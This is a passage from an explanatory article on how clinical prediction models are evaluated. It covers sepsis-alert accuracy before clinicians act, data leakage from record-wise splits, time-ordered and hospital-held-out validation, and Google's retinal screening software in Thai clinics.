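| Patient C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AUROC | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

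A ranks above both other patients over the whole stay but below both before the first order, although the model's output is the same in both rankings. With an alert threshold of 6, the alert for A fires only after a doctor has placed the first order.

### Accuracy before clinicians acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on real patients in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The hospital was already running Epic's model, so they analyzed the scores it had produced at the time. Late entries in the record therefore could not have inflated the results.

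A patient counted as septic if they met either of two official definitions, one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one from Medicare. The Medicare definition requires two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. The first sign of treatment was the earliest order for fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture. PPV and sensitivity are for the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6.

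| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model performs well in the first row, but many of its correct alerts came after the patient already had sepsis. The second row, which researchers usually report, is not a fair test of early warning because in 84.8% of the septic hospitalizations a clinician had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. In the third row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no more informative than picking an inpatient at random.

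The choice of proxy changes the result. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. When they used the fluid order instead, it was 0.61, just below the 0.62 for all scores before patients met the sepsis criteria. They used a fluid order as a sign of sepsis treatment, but fewer than a third of septic patients had one, and it typically came at about the time the patient met the criteria. The first sign of treatment was a lactate test in 47.1% of septic hospitalizations, antibiotics in 23.7% and blood cultures in 20.0%.

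A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may suspect sepsis without being sure, so an alert might still speed up antibiotic treatment. The fair cut-off for judging such alerts is therefore the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). The AUROC was 0.55 for predictions made before that order and 0.49 for those made before the first diagnostic order (lactate or blood culture), both too low to justify an alert.

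### Could shorter records explain the fall?

Cutting off the scores at the first order also leaves the model with less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at that point, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Any model might do worse with so much less data, whether or not it depended on clinicians' suspicions.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They divided the septic patients into five groups by the number of orders available at the start of treatment, and compared the two cut-offs within each group. Epic's model did worse before treatment in all five groups, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple comparison model that excluded current orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. The comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell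 from 0.62 to 0.47.

A model with no access to orders lost 0.09, and Epic's lost 0.15. This suggests that more than half of Epic's loss came from having less data, earlier in the illness, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did. The split is approximate because missing data may not affect both models equally, and nurses may measure vital signs more often when they are worried. Yang and colleagues argue that a before-and-after difference cannot measure the contribution of clinical judgment at all, because moving the cut-off also changes the data distribution and how common the outcome is. Kamran and colleagues limited this problem by including only patients who had at least one score before both their first order and the time they met the criteria, so the same hospitalizations appear at every cut-off. Their figures therefore don't cover people who arrived with sepsis.

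Using each patient's highest score creates a less obvious problem. The median septic patient at Michigan met the criteria five hours after admission, whereas the median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours. If the whole stay counts, the patient without sepsis has far more chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose each score had a 1% chance of being falsely high, independently of the others. With three scores an hour, the chance of at least one falsely high score would be 14% over five hours and 93% over 86 hours. Real scores change slowly, so the true effect is much smaller, but in the same direction.

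This probably helps explain how an AUROC could fall below 0.5, since it is hard to see why the model would give healthier patients higher risk scores. The 0.47 may therefore somewhat understate how well the model ranks patients. The same objection does not apply to the PPV of 5%, because a nurse or doctor would have to deal with every false alert during a long stay.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after they switched to the new version. The researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3,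 an international definition that combines suspected infection with a rise of at least two points in an organ failure score. They then moved the cut-off for scoring predictions to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, if one came earlier.

| Health system | Median scores per patient | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Median lead time before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
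| University of Michigan | 93 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 11 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

Lead time is the time from when the model's score first passes the alert threshold to the reference event, which here is the order. The table gives it only for septic patients whom the model flagged. Each site set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, so the other 40% had no warning.

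The small loss of 0.01 to 0.03 is good evidence that the new version does not simply pick up on clinicians' orders. It also beat the first version at every site; the old model's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues sensibly conclude that nobody should assume one model's collapse applies to the next, and that each model needs its own test against a stated proxy and time window.

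These AUROCs can't be compared directly with the 0.62 and 0.47 from Kamran and colleagues, whose study covered only inpatients. The new study includes emergency department visits, many by people who went home after a few hours. These patients are easy to rank as low risk, and their short stays leave little time for a falsely high score. In the table, the AUROC rises as the number of scores per patient falls. With only four sites, this could be a coincidence, and Wong, Currey and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those they catch in the hospital.

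They also left out some of the hardest cases. Following Epic's advice, they discarded first-hour scores for anyone without a blood count, which excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the septic encounters. A hospital using the model would have no reliable early score for those patients.

Another weakness is that clinicians saw the new model's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic only if someone orders them, so the alert may help create the case it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the sepsis rate at each site did not change after the switch, and point out that staff were already used to alerts from the old version. That makes a large distortion less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in the timing of orders.

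### A silent test of the same model

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores. They ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89 against Sepsis-3, 0.94 against a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 against the CDC's surveillance definition.

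They then applied the method of Kamran and colleagues, counting only scores from before blood culture or antibiotic orders. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall, and they concluded that the new model showed no significant loss before clinicians recognized sepsis. But they had defined Sepsis-3 onset as the time of the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already excluded most scores after those orders, and the new restriction removed few more. Under the Medicare-based definition, which dates onset from inflammation and organ failure, the AUROC did fall slightly.

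The lactate order was the more independent test, and there the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The AUPRC tends to rise when the outcome becomes more common in the sample, so the cut probably changed the mix of patients as well as the timing. A change in mix alone can lower the AUROC this much. With no cut, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall, and two thirds of all encounters were people who went home from that department. The drop to 0.75 therefore cannot be attributed entirely to clinicians' suspicion, and the absence of a drop for cultures and antibiotics is weak evidence that the model works without that suspicion.

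### Scoring every prediction

The highest score also hides the many times the model was wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Clinicians did not see the scores, and the hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients.

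They first calculated the AUROC in the usual way, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it, and got 0.86. Then, at each hour from the second onward, they took each patient's highest score over the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 across the hours. The PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means false alerts rose from about six per true alert to 24.

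Both figures describe the same model, patients and period. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased in the model's favor because the analyst picks which scores to keep based on when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows, and discards false alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay.

Hourly scores are not always this low. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for predictions of sepsis within eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, and the averaging probably explains another part. At Tufts, 72.4% of the cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a score that is simply higher at the start of a stay looks accurate when an analyst pools all the hours, but not when the analyst compares patients only with others at the same hour.

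Using each patient's highest score does not always make a model look better. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested their own sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care admissions. Scoring every hour gave an AUROC of 0.67. Using the highest score gave about the same AUROC when the researchers matched patients, which meant giving each patient without sepsis the onset time of a randomly chosen septic patient, measured from admission, and ignoring everything later. Without matching, the AUROC was lower, as one would expect if long stays had raised the highest scores of patients without sepsis. At Tufts, patients without sepsis typically stayed only 4.7 hours, so length of stay would have favored the model there.

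A hospital that wants hourly alerts should evaluate the hourly predictions. If it also reports the highest score, it should match the observation periods.

### Where the onset time comes from

All these tests depend on the time assigned to the start of sepsis, which clinicians' actions also affect. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods* compares three readings of the Sepsis-3 onset time in MIMIC-III, an older version of the public research database. The number of septic admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the reading. Changing the onset definition changed the AUROC by up to 6%, while choosing the best type of model raised it by 1–5%.

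Even an agreed onset time may be the wrong target. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, wrote case descriptions based on eight real sepsis patients and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Most evaluations would count an alert two hours before onset as a success, even though it came about five hours after clinicians would have wanted to treat.

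The survey had only eight cases, all of which turned out to be sepsis, and reading a short description is easier than noticing the same facts during a night shift. The seven hours are probably a better guide to when treatment would be justified than to when busy staff would begin it. Still, the lead time for Epic's second version looks short by comparison. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, its median was 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

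Labels drawn from orders have two further defects. First, Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom the staff missed completely does not count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An alert would help these patients most, but a model that identified them would be scored as raising false alarms. Second, if a doctor gives antibiotics in time to prevent organ failure, the patient may never meet the criteria, and a correct alert then also counts as false.

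### Choosing a proxy and measuring lead time

Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators choose the proxy before seeing the results. They describe four kinds of proxy, which differ in how soon they follow a clinician's first concern.

| Proxy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documented suspicion | A ward-round note that mentions a possible leak after surgery | Staff may write it late or not at all |
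| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate test or unplanned scan | A routine protocol can trigger it without any suspicion |
| Treatment | Antibiotics or transfer to intensive care | It follows a decision the clinician has already made |
| Later documentation | Discharge diagnosis or complication grade | It can lag the first concern by days |

A team would state which proxy it uses for the moment a clinician first became concerned, and how it handles patients without one, routine orders, and missing times. It would then repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. Kamran and colleagues showed why this is necessary when they got an AUROC of 0.61 with one order as the proxy and 0.53 with another. A good result supports a claim about prediction before the order used, but not before the clinician became concerned, because no database records that moment.

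A vendor may make the stronger claim that its model detects a deterioration before the staff do. To test this, Yang and colleagues ask for a separate judgment of when the deterioration first became visible in the record. Reviewers read each patient's record as it stood at a series of times, without seeing the model's output, the later treatment or the outcome. The sample has to include patients who recovered without a complication, so that reviewers don't learn to expect one.

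Suppose reviewers see nothing wrong in the record as it stood at midnight, but do see a clear departure from normal recovery at 06:00, and the doctor orders blood cultures at 10:00. The change became visible at some point after midnight and no later than 06:00, so the staff took between four and ten hours to act on it. The meaning of the model's lead time then depends on when the alert fired:

- At 23:00, it was a forecast, since the record did not yet show the change. It came 11 hours before the order.
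- At 03:00, nobody can tell whether it was a forecast or a detection.
- At 08:00, it detected a change that was already visible, two hours before the doctor acted.

Without the reviewers, the 23:00 alert would look like the best of the three. It might be, but a chronically high score can also cross the threshold days before an unrelated infection. At Oregon, a quarter of the flagged septic patients had crossed it more than 42 hours before the first order, and the model is unlikely to have detected an infection in all of them.

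Yang and colleagues propose a method but report no data on it, so nobody yet knows how well reviewers would agree or what the work would cost. They suggest fully reviewing a limited sample, with a second, independent review of part of it. They also advise doing this while the model runs silently, because a visible alert can prompt clinicians to place an order sooner, and the team measures the model's lead time against that order.

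## Splitting data by patient, date and hospital

Even with fair inputs and sensible scoring, a test overstates accuracy if the test patients are more like the training patients than future patients will be. This similarity depends on the split, the rule that decides which data are used to train the model and which to test it. A good split keeps whatever will be new in use out of the training data, and each kind of split supports a different claim.

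| Held out of training | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|
| Random recordings from each patient | Accuracy on more recordings of the same patients from the same period |
| Later recordings from each patient | Accuracy on known patients in the future |
| Whole patients | Accuracy on new patients, same hospitals and period |
| Everyone after a certain date | Accuracy on patients in a later period |
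| A whole hospital | Accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data |

A team can report results from more than one kind of split. *Generalized Bayesian Clustering with Regression for Unaligned Longitudinal Binary Data* (2026) models patients' seizure records. One of its tests holds back ten recorded days from each patient with enough data, and another holds back whole patients.

### How a model can score well by recognizing patients

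Suppose 50 people, half of them with a disease, each make 100 voice recordings, and every recording is labeled by whether its speaker has the disease. A record-wise split randomly assigns 80% of the 5,000 recordings to training, which puts about 80 of each person's recordings in the training set and 20 in the test set. A model could then give each test recording the label of the most similar training recording. If people's voices are distinctive, the two recordings nearly always come from the same person, and the model scores close to 100% without learning anything about the disease.

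A patient-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, for example with 40 people in training and 10 in testing. The closest training match to a test recording now comes from a different person, whose label is right about half the time, so the same model scores about 50%.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, showed this with 8,267 two-second segments of real brain recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They trained a classifier to tell the people apart, without giving it any diagnoses, then replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis. The resulting predictions separated depressed from healthy people with an AUROC of 1.000.

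A model trained on the actual diagnoses scored 0.9996 with a record-wise split and 0.939 with a patient-wise one. The recordings may therefore contain a real sign of depression, but the record-wise score can't show whether the model detected that sign or recognized the patients. The record-wise score is the less trustworthy of the two, even though it varied far less between repeats (a standard deviation of 0.0004, against 0.045).

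Leaving time between a person's training and test recordings doesn't solve the problem. In another dataset, with 15 people, Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier on the first day's recordings. It still identified people with 75% accuracy 199 days later, compared with 7% for guessing.

### Measured inflation from record-wise splits

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, changed how the data were split while keeping the data and type of model fixed. One task was to detect Parkinson's disease from six or seven voice recordings from each of 32 people, and another was to estimate its severity from about 140 home recordings from each of 42 patients. They scored the severity estimates by R², the share of the variation that a model explains. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of about 0, and a negative R² means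 the model did worse than that.

Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, using 124,427 pairs of heart tracings and blood pressure readings from 7,412 people. *Non-Contact Detection of Apnea-like Breathing Cessations Using Laser Speckle Pattern Analysis* tested a system that uses a laser to detect pauses in breathing.

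| Task | Measure | Record-wise | Patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression from brain activity | AUROC | 0.9996 | 0.939 |
| Parkinson's disease from voice | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Parkinson's severity from voice | R² | 0.105 | −0.037 |
| Systolic pressure from heart tracing | Correlation | 0.56–0.61 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Pauses in breathing from laser | Accuracy | 87.0% | 84.9% |

The size of the voice result is uncertain because only eight of the 32 people were healthy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.200 runs from 0.087 to 0.330. The blood pressure comparison is imperfect because Mousavi and colleagues limited each person to six pairs in the patient-wise test but used all pairs in the record-wise test, where a single person contributed as many as 3,689. Still, the patient-wise result is poor. For men, the average systolic error was 11.8 mmHg, compared with 12.3 mmHg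 from predicting the median pressure for every man.

The laser system lost little accuracy when the data were split by patient, probably because its label describes the breathing in one recording, not a fixed trait of the person, so recognizing the person does little to help predict it. But the standard deviation of its accuracy rose from 3.0 to 11.6 percentage points. In one patient-wise fold, accuracy fell to 66.7% because of one person with unusual signals. A hospital would want to know this before using the system on new patients.

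Record-wise splitting is still common. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor, like the one in a smartwatch. Of the six studies it examines closely, the two oldest report systolic errors of about 9 to 11 mmHg and some recent ones report about 2 mmHg, but the studies with the lowest errors don't report a patient-wise split. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed cut scans into slices or patches. Few of those that trained neural networks on these pieces reported keeping all of a person's images on the same side of the split.

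Some teams defend splitting by recording. *Multimodal deep learning for acute myocardial infarction detection from 12-lead electrocardiogram* did this on the grounds that patients often have several tracings in real practice, and that separating patients would leave less varied data. Hospitals do see returning patients, but a test of that situation would use their later tracings. A random split also trains the model on tracings made after the ones it is tested on.

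### Devices calibrated to each user

A patient-wise split is too strict for a device that each user calibrates. Most cuffless blood pressure monitors need a few cuff readings from the wearer, because the relation between pulse signal and blood pressure varies from person to person. Keeping all of a wearer's data out of training would test the monitor without the calibration it has in normal use.

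*Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (Mathew, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average systolic error of 4.75 mmHg for people whose data were also in training and 6.34 mmHg for new people. The dataset included only adults with normal blood pressure, with a standard deviation of about 9 mmHg. Predicting the average for everyone would therefore give an error of roughly 7 mmHg, only slightly worse than the best model's error on new people.

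The 4.75 also needs careful interpretation. Neighboring stretches of one recording share the same heart rate and blood vessel state, so randomly splitting one person's data makes the test easier than using the device a week later. Potail and colleagues recommend training on earlier parts of a recording, testing on later ones, and reporting accuracy hours, days or weeks after calibration.

A calibrated device should also have to beat a simple rule that repeats the last cuff reading. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026) argues that results from calibrated models show how well they predict change since calibration, not absolute pressure. Such rules can be very accurate. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of repeated clinical assessments, copying the previous value was right about 96% of the time.

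### When separating patients is not enough

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) starts with studies that already split their data by patient. These studies typically record a few dozen people for weeks and cut the recordings into thousands of windows. Alve cites a review of 65 smartphone studies, which had a median of 52 participants.

Alve simulated studies with 20, 40 or 80 participants, each contributing 8 to 30 windows, in which the data had no relation to the diagnosis. A valid test at the 5% level should report an effect in about 5% of such studies. A test that treated every window as independent reported an effect in 70–80%, and adding participants did not reduce this rate. In a study of 40 people with about 20 windows each, that test counts about 800 independent observations when there are only 40, so a chance difference between a few people looks like strong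 evidence. Giving each person one score and resampling people, a standard way to get a confidence interval, reduced the rate of false findings to 10–17%.

A permutation test worked best. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses among the participants, keeping each person's windows together, and reruns the entire analysis many times to see how often shuffled diagnoses do as well as the real ones. The test gave false findings in 2.5–10% of the simulated studies, most often in those with only 20 people.

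The rerun has to include the choice of model. When Alve let the analysis pick the best of eight candidates and shuffled the diagnoses only after the choice, the false findings rose to 24%. Repeating the choice in every shuffle brought them down to 4%. (Each figure comes from 60 simulated studies at most, so they are approximate.)

On real data, the test supported one model but not another. A model that detected depression from wrist movement in 55 people had an AUROC of 0.928, and none of 201 shuffles scored as high. A model that used smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom had depressive symptoms, scored 0.636, and nine of 57 shuffles did at least as well. It detected one of the seven students with symptoms, and its score ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six random assignments of students to folds.

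A team should therefore repeat a patient-wise split several times and report the range, after checking that the splits differ. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before using GroupKFold, a common software tool for patient-wise splits, produced the same split all ten times.

### Preprocessing before the split

Before training, a team usually fills in missing values, puts measurements on a common scale and discards less useful inputs. If it does this using the whole dataset, information from the test patients enters the training process even when the split is sound.

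Choosing inputs by their relation to the diagnosis before splitting the data distorts test results the most. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had measurements of gene activity from 22,277 probes in the blood of 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. If none of the probes were related to the disease, about 22 would still differ between patients and healthy people at a significance level of 0.001 by chance. Choosing the best probes using all 59 people favors chance differences that are also present in the test data. With 50 probes chosen this way, the AUROC was 0.998, but it fell to 0.711 when the researchers chose the probes again within each training set.

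They also tried keeping the 50 probes that varied most, without using the diagnoses, and found no inflation (0.502 when the probes were chosen on everyone and 0.518 when chosen within the training sets). They conclude that the risk comes from using the diagnoses. But both scores are at the level of guessing, and leakage has little to inflate when a model has learned nothing. *bioLeak* cites work showing that preprocessing without labels can also bias a test. Fitting every step on the training data alone takes little work and avoids having to decide which steps are safe.

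An input calculated from the labels can also inflate measured performance when data are split by patient. In a small simulated example, *bioLeak* added a column with each patient's average outcome, and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.92 although no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A time-ordered split simulates a hospital starting to use a model on a given day. The model might, for example, predict death within 90 days of admission.

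1. Choose a launch date, such as 1 January 2025.
2. Train on patients admitted up to 3 October 2024, whose 90 days are over by the launch date.
3. Leave out patients admitted between those dates.
4. Test on patients admitted from January to June 2025, once their outcomes are known.
5. Move the launch date to 1 July 2025 and repeat.

The gap in step 3 should be as long as it takes for the outcome to be known. Patients in the gap who have already died should also be left out of training, even though their outcome is certain, because the model would otherwise be trained on recent deaths without recent survivors.

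When data is split by date, patients who return can appear on both sides of the split. To test only on new patients, *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* excluded the 38 of 2,694 patients whose records spanned a cut-off date.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, built software for repeated tests of this kind. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on health and machine learning had tested its models over time. The software tests each model on every later period, not only the next one, because hospitals may use a risk score for years. It also compares training on all past data with training on only the latest four periods. Using all past data was often better, but the recent window did better in some datasets. However, the training data run right up to the launch date, so a model of five-year cancer survival "launched" in 2005 is trained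 on outcomes that nobody knew until 2010.

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compared a random split of patients with a time-ordered one to measure what the random split can miss. The models predicted when a child in intensive care would switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, and the time-ordered test used the most recent 20% of patients.

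| Model | AUROC, random patients | AUROC, latest patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.780 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.838 | 0.743 |
| LightGBM, a set of decision trees | 0.797 | 0.756 |

The AUPRC of the logistic regression fell from 0.065 to 0.034. The trees also moved ahead of the neural network, so a random split could lead a team to choose the wrong model. This is one dataset with one cut-off date, and the drop might have been smaller with a different year. The drop also reflects both changes in patients and care and changes in how the hospital recorded its data, and separating the two would take another comparison.

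Public data may not contain the dates this method needs. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so sorting by those dates mixes the years, but it also gives a three-year period for each patient. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* used those periods to train on patients from 2008–2016 and test on those from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, and did all scaling and model selection on the earlier group. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) instead sorted admissions by a field called "anchor_year", which it describes as the real year. If the database releases only three-year periods, as the event-graph paper and Zhou and colleagues report, that field is not the real year and the split still mixed past and future.

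### Recent patients with short follow-up

*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a further problem with long-term predictions, using breast cancer data. The study had 25,511 mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020, when the records of who developed cancer also ended.

In a test of five-year cancer prediction with follow-up to August 2020, a mammogram from March 2019 counts as a case if the woman was diagnosed with cancer in January 2020. If she stayed well, the scan is excluded, because it can't count as healthy without follow-up to March 2024. Every recent scan left in the test is therefore a cancer case, so a model can score well by distinguishing new scans from old ones.

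Ranking scans by date alone, with later scans as riskier, gave a five-year AUROC of 0.96. The model didn't receive the date, but scanners and procedures change over the years, and a separate network could estimate the year from the image with an AUROC of 0.83. Xu and colleagues then extended the cancer records to August 2025 and trained the same kind of model again.

| Years ahead | AUROC, records to 2020 | AUROC, records to 2025 |
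|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Outcomes further in the future are normally harder to predict, so accuracy that rises with the prediction horizon is a warning sign. The team split the data by woman throughout, but this did not prevent the error. Because the team trained a separate model on each version of the records, the drop of 0.18 at five years reflects bias in both training and testing.

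Simulated data with no real signal confirmed the mechanism. Five-year AUROCs reached about 0.73 to 0.74 for two of the three model types, and about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three when recent healthy patients also had fewer documented visits, as they did in the mammography records. Reweighting the remaining patients, a standard statistical correction, lowered one of these scores only from 0.806 to 0.779, because weights can't replace missing healthy patients. Extending the follow-up lowered it to 0.513.

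Xu and colleagues require at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest scan for predictions n years ahead. A team that can't wait can remove the recent patients or predict over a shorter horizon. Waiting is better than removing patients, because removal still left an AUROC of 0.630 in the harder simulation, where the true value was 0.5.

### Holding out a hospital

A team with data from several hospitals can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* used this method with seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, to test a model that identifies the cause of a respiratory infection. The average AUROC across pathogens fell from 0.770 in internal validation to 0.684 at the held-out hospitals. All seven hospitals shared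 a surveillance protocol, laboratory workflow and study period, so the drop might be larger at a hospital elsewhere.

The loss in performance at new hospitals can also be small. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, a model predicting death among 1,782 patients at four hospitals had an AUROC of 0.769 on its own training data and 0.753 on held-out hospitals. Part of even that difference arises because models usually score higher on the patients they were trained on.

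A model can also identify the group a patient came from. In the gene data, 22 of the 23 people in one recruitment group had Parkinson's disease, and the group could be predicted from blood measurements with an AUROC of 0.906 even among people who all had the disease. A patient-wise split doesn't stop a model from using the group as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because people from the same group appear in both the training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested only the other group, which had 18 patients and 18 healthy people, and the AUROC for diagnosis was still 0.838. The shortcut therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, though with only 36 people the confidence interval runs from 0.626 to 1.000.

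Few teams test their models at another hospital. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%), and most of those compared public datasets, sometimes different yearly editions of the same one. For a hospital that plans to buy a model, the most relevant split is one that leaves out whole hospitals. The model's performance at the buyer's site may still fall anywhere in the range across sites, so the buyer will also need a local check. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients and uses it only there learns more from a time-ordered split of its own records.

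## Testing on images and signals as clinics capture and store them

A test at a held-out hospital can still overstate accuracy if that hospital supplied only its good images. The device, the person operating it and several pieces of software can each alter an image or body signal before it reaches the model. Researchers usually receive the data after these steps, when someone has already discarded the failed images and recordings.

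### From the sensor to the model

When a nurse photographs a patient's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, the camera limits the detail. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) lists cameras of 2 to 18 megapixels in Thailand's national eye screening program alone. A bleed nine pixels wide in an 18-megapixel photograph would be about three pixels wide in a 2-megapixel photograph of the same area. The photograph also depends on the nurse's aim and focus and on the light in the room. Software then compresses the file to save space, an archive may convert it to another format, and the model's own code shrinks it to a fixed size.

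A pulse signal from a wristwatch goes through similar steps. The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. A loose strap, a cold hand or a swinging arm disturbs the reading. The watch takes a fixed number of readings per second, smooths them and sends them to a phone, sometimes only as averages.

| Step | What a research dataset usually hides | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
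| Device and settings | The variety of devices in use, if one or two models supplied all the data | Report accuracy for each device in use, including the oldest |
| Operator | Hurried staff and limited time for retakes | Have the usual staff collect the data, and keep every attempt |
| Lighting or motion | Dim rooms, walking wearers | Record in working clinics, or over a wearer's whole day |
| Compression | How much detail the files lost before anyone shared them | Put original files through the clinic's compression and rerun the model |
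| Resolution and sampling rate | Devices that record less detail | Reduce the test data to the lowest level in use |
| File conversion | The original format | Compare the model's outputs before and after conversion |
| Archive | Failed and deleted captures | Count captures at the device and compare with the archive |

Several of these tests run the unchanged model on the same file before and after a single step, so any difference in output comes from that step, not the patients. Counting the patients who cross the alert threshold is useful because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Simulated changes don't fully match real ones. Shrinking an 18-megapixel photograph reproduces a cheap camera's pixel count but not its lens, and artificial blur differs from the blur caused by eye movement.

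### Google's retinal software in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Google trained a model to grade its severity from photographs. The main laboratory test for Thailand used about 25,000 photographs from the national screening program. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model detected disease serious enough to refer with a sensitivity of 0.968 and a specificity of 0.956. The program's own graders, who were doctors, nurses and technicians, had a sensitivity of 0.734 and a specificity of 0.980.

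Google then put the software into 11 clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. Previously, a nurse sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for a result. The software was supposed to return one within 10 minutes.

Google's AI for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, while nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also delayed the clinics. Each upload took 60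 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. MIT Technology Review quotes a nurse whose clinic could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours.

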